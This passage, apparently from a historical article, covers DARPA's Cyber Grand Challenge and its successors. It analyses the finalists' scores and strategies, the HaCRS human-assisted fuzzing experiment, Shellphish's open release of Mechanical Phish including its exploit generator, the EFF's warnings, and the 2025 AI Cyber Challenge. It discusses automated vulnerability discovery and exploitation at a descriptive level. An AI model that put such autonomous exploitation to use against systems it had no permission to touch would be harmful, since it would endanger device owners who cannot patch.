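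That depends on whether the difference lasted all game and on which system benefits. If Mechanical Phish had received Xandra's average in every round, it would have scored about 3,900 more points, roughly half of the 7,584-point gap between them. The two would have finished almost level only if Xandra had also received Mechanical Phish's average.

Mayhem had a more serious failure and still won. It captured its last flag in round 49. It was designed to send at least a decoy every round, so Rebert's team realised something was wrong when the records showed it sending nothing. In round 67 the team asked DARPA to restart the machine if it had stopped submitting exploits. DARPA's log shows that Mayhem was still submitting them, but for programs that had already left the game. fuzyll attributes this to Mayhem taking too long to receive data.

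The referees paused the game for 20 minutes and found no fault in their own server. DARPA agreed to a restart if every other team consented, but the vote failed. Mayhem kept submitting valid patches, and the log records one accepted exploit in the last round. By fuzyll's figures, its score from round 50 on was almost exactly what an entrant doing nothing would have scored. It finished 11,542 points ahead of such an entrant and earned that whole margin in the first half.

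### Replaying the game with other strategies

Team Shellphish recalculated its score under three other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a program only after attacking with it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Actual result | 254,452 | 3rd |

The first strategy would have beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points on the published scores, a little less than the "over 1,500" that the team states. Shellphish would have won $2 million instead of $750,000.

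All three calculations assume that the other six machines would have done exactly what they did in the final. For the two strategies without patches, Shellphish also made the pessimistic assumption that once an exploit had worked against any team, it would have worked against Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. On the other hand, some teams may have held back exploits that would have worked only on an unpatched program. Shellphish thought this unlikely to matter much, because Mayhem patched only ten programs and so remained a target for most exploits.

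For the winning strategy, the team reused the availability scores its patches had received in the real game. About 15 more program-rounds with a lost flag would have erased the strategy's narrow margin.

Davidson calculated how many points each team gained or lost by defending its programs, and his results support the estimate of how Mechanical Phish would have done without patching. It lost 25,308 points on programs that nobody exploited and gained 13,162 on the others, for a net loss of 12,146. The team itself put the loss at 12,613. Avoiding a loss of either size would have moved Mechanical Phish above Xandra. Only Mayhem and Xandra gained from defending, by 8,372 and 1,630 points respectively.

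The same figures suggest that patching too many programs was only part of the problem. Mechanical Phish would have lost at most 12,400 points from one round of downtime on each of the 62 programs that no machine exploited, about half of what it actually lost on those programs. If it had lost nothing else on them, patching everything would have gained roughly as many points as it lost. The rest of the loss presumably came from repeated submissions, withdrawn patches and reduced availability.

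The result for doing nothing attracted the most attention, and fuzyll found it independently. His total was 258,500 points rather than the team's 255,678 because he counted a program as exploited only in rounds when an exploit succeeded. Both totals are higher than Rubeus's 251,759. But if an idle entrant had taken Shellphish's place, the other teams would have lost no flags to Mechanical Phish and would have scored more. Rubeus would have passed the team's figure for the idle entrant if Mechanical Phish alone had caused about 40 of Rubeus's 87 losses. The idle entrant might also have scored more, since fuzyll's calculation counts Mechanical Phish's exploits against it. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that an idle entrant would have finished third.

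Doing nothing scored so well because only the other machines' exploits counted. The qualifier had also tested patches against exploits written by the challenges' authors. The organisers dropped this test for the final because they expected patches to change too much for those exploits to keep working. The final therefore did not test Mechanical Phish's patches for the 62 programs that no machine exploited.

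## Release, successors and the dispute over autonomous hacking, 2016 to 2026

### Playing alongside people

The DEF CON game for human teams began within days of the final. Its organisers had copied the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the winning machine could play against people, and Mayhem entered as its own team. Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, so it could let Mechanical Phish help its human players.

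The team wrote the connecting software during the contest. When the players tested a program for flaws, Mechanical Phish recorded what they typed and used it as a starting point for its own analysis. In their 2018 article, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the machine found more than half of the team's vulnerabilities by building on the players' inputs, and that it could not have found some of these alone. The article gives neither the number of vulnerabilities nor an estimate of how many the players would have found without the machine.

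*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a paper by members of the team, describes an extension of Mechanical Phish that asked people for help when its own methods got stuck. The system chose the tasks and judged whether the answers were useful. The team members tested it under controlled conditions with people who had no training in security.

People could help with some checks that defeated both AFL and angr. Suppose a program converts typed text into a number and later tests that number. The conversion code may take different branches for different characters. When angr follows the original text through this code, the conditions it collects may rule out any other number, so angr cannot pass the later test, but a person can type a different number. People also understand what a program is for, so someone who loses a game can try to win it, and winning may run code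 that no automatic method has reached.

Each helper saw a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions and a terminal for using the program. The system gave points for reaching new code. It also listed messages nobody had yet made the program print, and suggested words it seemed to recognise. In a separate test, these hints roughly doubled the number of useful inputs for programs whose purpose was easy to grasp, and nearly tripled it for the others.

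The experiment covered 85 of DARPA's 250 contest programs, chosen because people could use them by typing text. Just over 300 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, produced 21,268 different inputs for about $2,000. Five computer science students added another 115.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 47.2% |
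| AFL alone | 28 | 42.9% |
| AFL and angr | 36 | 44.9% |
| AFL and people | 48 | 52.4% |
| AFL, angr and people | 56 | 53.5% |

People alone reached more code than AFL but crashed only one program, when a student created a variable with a blank name. Their inputs were useful mainly as material for AFL to change. Adding people to AFL led to 20 more crashes, adding angr led to eight more, and adding both led to 28 more, which suggests that people and angr mostly helped with different programs.

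One program took pizza orders and required the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52% of its code and the automatic methods 19%. Another stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. Its flaw appeared only after many near-misses, such as misspellings of those words. The program printed a gloomy message when it started, which prompted the workers to type some of the banned words. AFL found the flaw within an hour when it started from the workers' inputs, but not when it started from angr's.

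The choice of programs favoured people, because it left out the nearly two-thirds of DARPA's programs that did not use text a person could easily type. Even within the 85, people were less help on six programs that required technical knowledge and whose purpose a layperson could not easily follow. On those six, adding people to AFL left the share of code reached at about 17%, while adding angr raised it to 42% and adding both raised it to 49%.

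### The open-source release

Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish after the final. In January 2017, the team believed it was still the only finalist to have published its entire system. It had relied heavily on free software, including AFL and Z3, and wanted to contribute in return. It also hoped that others would develop the system further. Its members did not expect DARPA to repeat the contest, but thought the code would help newcomers enter if the community organised one itself.

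The release spanned more than 30 code repositories. It included angr, the tools that could work outside the contest (such as Driller, Rex and Patcherex) and the parts that ran the game (such as Meister and Farnsworth). Shellphish also published tools it had not used in the final, including Fidget, CGrex and a program for measuring how much a patch slowed its target.

Shellphish warned in *The Mechanical Phish*, its guide to the release, that the complete system "might not install without extreme effort". There was little documentation, and some of the code probably still pointed to addresses on the laboratory's internal network. The guide also listed several known faults from the final, including the stray check that had prevented exploits for challenges with multiple binaries. The developers were doctoral students who had to publish papers and graduate, so they offered only limited support.

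angr lasted best. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the contest made it much faster and more reliable, and that other laboratories and companies went on to use the improved version. They also used Ramblr to patch programs from other hacking contests. The public code of Meister, which had little use outside the Cyber Grand Challenge, last changed in November 2016.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning

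On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an essay by Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula (Morris, 2016) on the dangers of this research. They admired the contest and saw how it might help defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, so easy automatic searching could reduce the attacker's advantage.

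The EFF worried about machines that also write and launch exploits. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread across the internet in 1988. The EFF imagined a modern version that discovered new flaws as it went, perhaps released by accident. Defenders could try to counter it with automatic patches, but many devices cannot receive them. Some need a physical connection to update their software. For others, the manufacturer never set up a way to send updates, or stopped providing them while people still used the device. A filter on the network could block some attacks, but it cannot read encrypted traffic unless the network's owner breaks the encryption, which creates other security problems.

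The essay also argues that an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat is fairly safe today because a skilled attacker would need days or weeks to break into it and would gain little. A machine that finds and exploits flaws by itself removes most of that labour. It could attack every device with a certain type of processor, including many that no person would bother with.

Morris found some comfort in a report that programs like Mayhem did not learn as they operated. That is little reassurance, because a worm of this kind would only have to repeat the same search on each new target.

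The EFF did not want to stop the research and doubted that anyone could. It asked security researchers to take precautions in proportion to the risk, as biologists do when they choose between a mask and a sealed laboratory. The precautions might range from encrypting their disks to working only on computers with no network connection. The EFF also proposed a meeting like the one at Asilomar in 1975, where geneticists discussed the safety of their work. There, the experts would write their own guidelines, without new rules from government.

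DARPA presented the technology as a defence. In *DARPA*, a Department of Defense news report on the final, programme manager Mike Walker asked the audience to imagine a text message saying that a company's security system had found a new flaw in its document reader and written a patch. He hoped that a previously unknown flaw would one day no longer guarantee an attacker's success. The military buys much of its software from ordinary vendors, so he expected it to benefit from openly available defences along with everyone else. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, promised a foundation for security, "not invulnerability".

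Walker also said that the machines needed a huge amount of engineering before they could protect real networks. The EFF agreed that they would need major changes to work on ordinary software, so it thought the machines probably needed no extra precautions. But the EFF was concerned with devices that nobody could patch, whereas Walker's hopes depended on people installing the patches.

One question the EFF suggested researchers ask about their own tools was how hard it would be to turn a tool for finding and patching flaws into one for exploiting them. For Mechanical Phish this took no work, because Shellphish had published Rex, the part of the system that wrote exploits. Rex could run separately from the rest of the system and did not need a program's source code.

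Mechanical Phish was built for DECREE, which nobody used outside research and contests. Team Shellphish called it a "glorified research prototype" that could also analyse, exploit and patch Linux programs, but only if they used very few system calls. DECREE also lacked standard protections, which gave the system's exploits an advantage. Mechanical Phish could not spread by itself. It sent its exploits to DARPA's server, and Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues noted that a system for real cyber warfare might need far more complex software to deal with its surroundings.

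The EFF also asked what would happen if a hostile state or a criminal group obtained the code. Either would have gained a working design and several useful tools, but would still have had to do most of the engineering needed to make the system work on ordinary software. This made the release fairly safe in 2016, but it was a weak safeguard for the future because the remaining work was mainly laborious, and a well-funded group could do it.

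### Artiphishell and the AI Cyber Challenge

The EFF had asked what would happen if a later contest used commonplace software. DARPA held such a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), 42 teams entered and seven reached the final of August 2025, which lasted about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Members of the winning team led the study, but they worked with the organisers and other finalists and took the results from the official database.

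The machines received the source code of real open-source projects written in C and Java, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The largest had 4.9 million lines. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the projects, most of them modelled on past flaws. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others covered only a recent change to it.

The machines did not attack each other. A proof of vulnerability only had to make a program crash or otherwise misbehave, as in the 2015 qualifier. It earned at most two points, while a patch earned up to six. DARPA had moved to real software but dropped the requirement to turn a crash into control of a machine or a leak of secret data.

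Shellphish entered Artiphishell, a new system with 53 components. It used language models to write starting inputs for its fuzzers and to look for suspicious code. Other models then tried to write an input that reached this code and triggered the flaw. Artiphishell was also the only finalist in which language models annotated programs to give the fuzzer more information about its progress. According to Zhang and colleagues' list of techniques, only the winning system, Atlantis, still used Driller's central method of combining fuzzing with symbolic execution.

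Artiphishell came fifth. The table gives the official scores. Its submission counts are calculated from the totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| System | Points | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 |
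| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 31 proofs Artiphishell submitted, 28 were correct, as many as Buttercup, the second-placed system from Trail of Bits. It fell behind on patches. All 11 were correct, but Zhang and colleagues suspect this owed much to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch. Artiphishell tested patched programs with five minutes of fuzzing and waited at least an hour before submitting a patch, although patches lost value with time.

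In 2016 Mechanical Phish patched almost everything and withdrew 17 patches. Nine years later, its successor, Artiphishell, may have been too cautious about patching. Artiphishell earned 54.3 points for patches, while a competing system, RoboDuck, earned 101.6, even though RoboDuck submitted 43 incorrect patches and lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties.

Technical faults may have hurt Artiphishell more than caution did. After the final, Shellphish reported several faults, including a misconfigured language-model budget. The system spent only about $2,900 of its $50,000 on language models, while Atlantis spent $29,400. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor reliability kept many of Artiphishell's techniques from earning points. They also warn that it is often impossible to tell from the final's records whether a system missed a flaw because its methods were too weak or because something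 had broken.

Their own experiments suggest that reliability mattered a lot. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions, and Claude Code, a general-purpose programming assistant, correctly patched 33 when given inputs that triggered the flaws. They estimate that a machine applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

### Open and restricted tools in 2026

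Besides the planted flaws, the finalists found 25 previously unknown flaws in 10 open-source projects and had patches for 12 of them. Automatic tools could now find new flaws in common software, and the EFF had recommended precautions for this situation.

All seven finalists' systems were to become open source, but the organisers and their partners reported the new flaws privately to each project and withheld the details until a fix was out or, usually, 90 days had passed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the published systems to write exploits, but argue that the systems help defenders on balance because they repair flaws as well as find them.

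In early 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Shellphish had let anyone download Mechanical Phish. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's performance as striking and expect rapid progress in both attack and defence.

The EFF's questions help explain the difference. Mechanical Phish needed much work before it could threaten ordinary computers, while a model that already exploits ordinary software does not need that work. Restricting access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It also lets a company withdraw access to a model on its own servers, which is impossible once code is published.

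Defenders may need that time, because repairs are harder to check than discoveries. An input that crashes a program proves it has a flaw, but a patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code passed every automatic test, but experts who read them found they were wrong. The experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect patch would not help owners of devices that cannot be updated.

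One argument for open release is that a company choosing partners for a selective programme may leave out the small groups of volunteers behind many open-source projects, even if much other software relies on their work. Zhang and colleagues point out that open models would offer these projects lower costs, more transparency and the freedom to adapt the tools. Publication also allows outsiders to examine a system and build on it, as other laboratories and companies did with angr. If several groups can build such tools, as the EFF assumed, one developer's restrictions delay attackers only until another group catches up or releases its own.

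However, people who need a tool may be unable to use it even when its code is public. Mechanical Phish ran on 64 servers and was hard to install. The 2025 finalists ran on large cloud systems with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, which Zhang and colleagues see as a barrier for individual developers. They recommend cheaper versions that run on a single machine, and future contests with a separate category for systems with limited resources.
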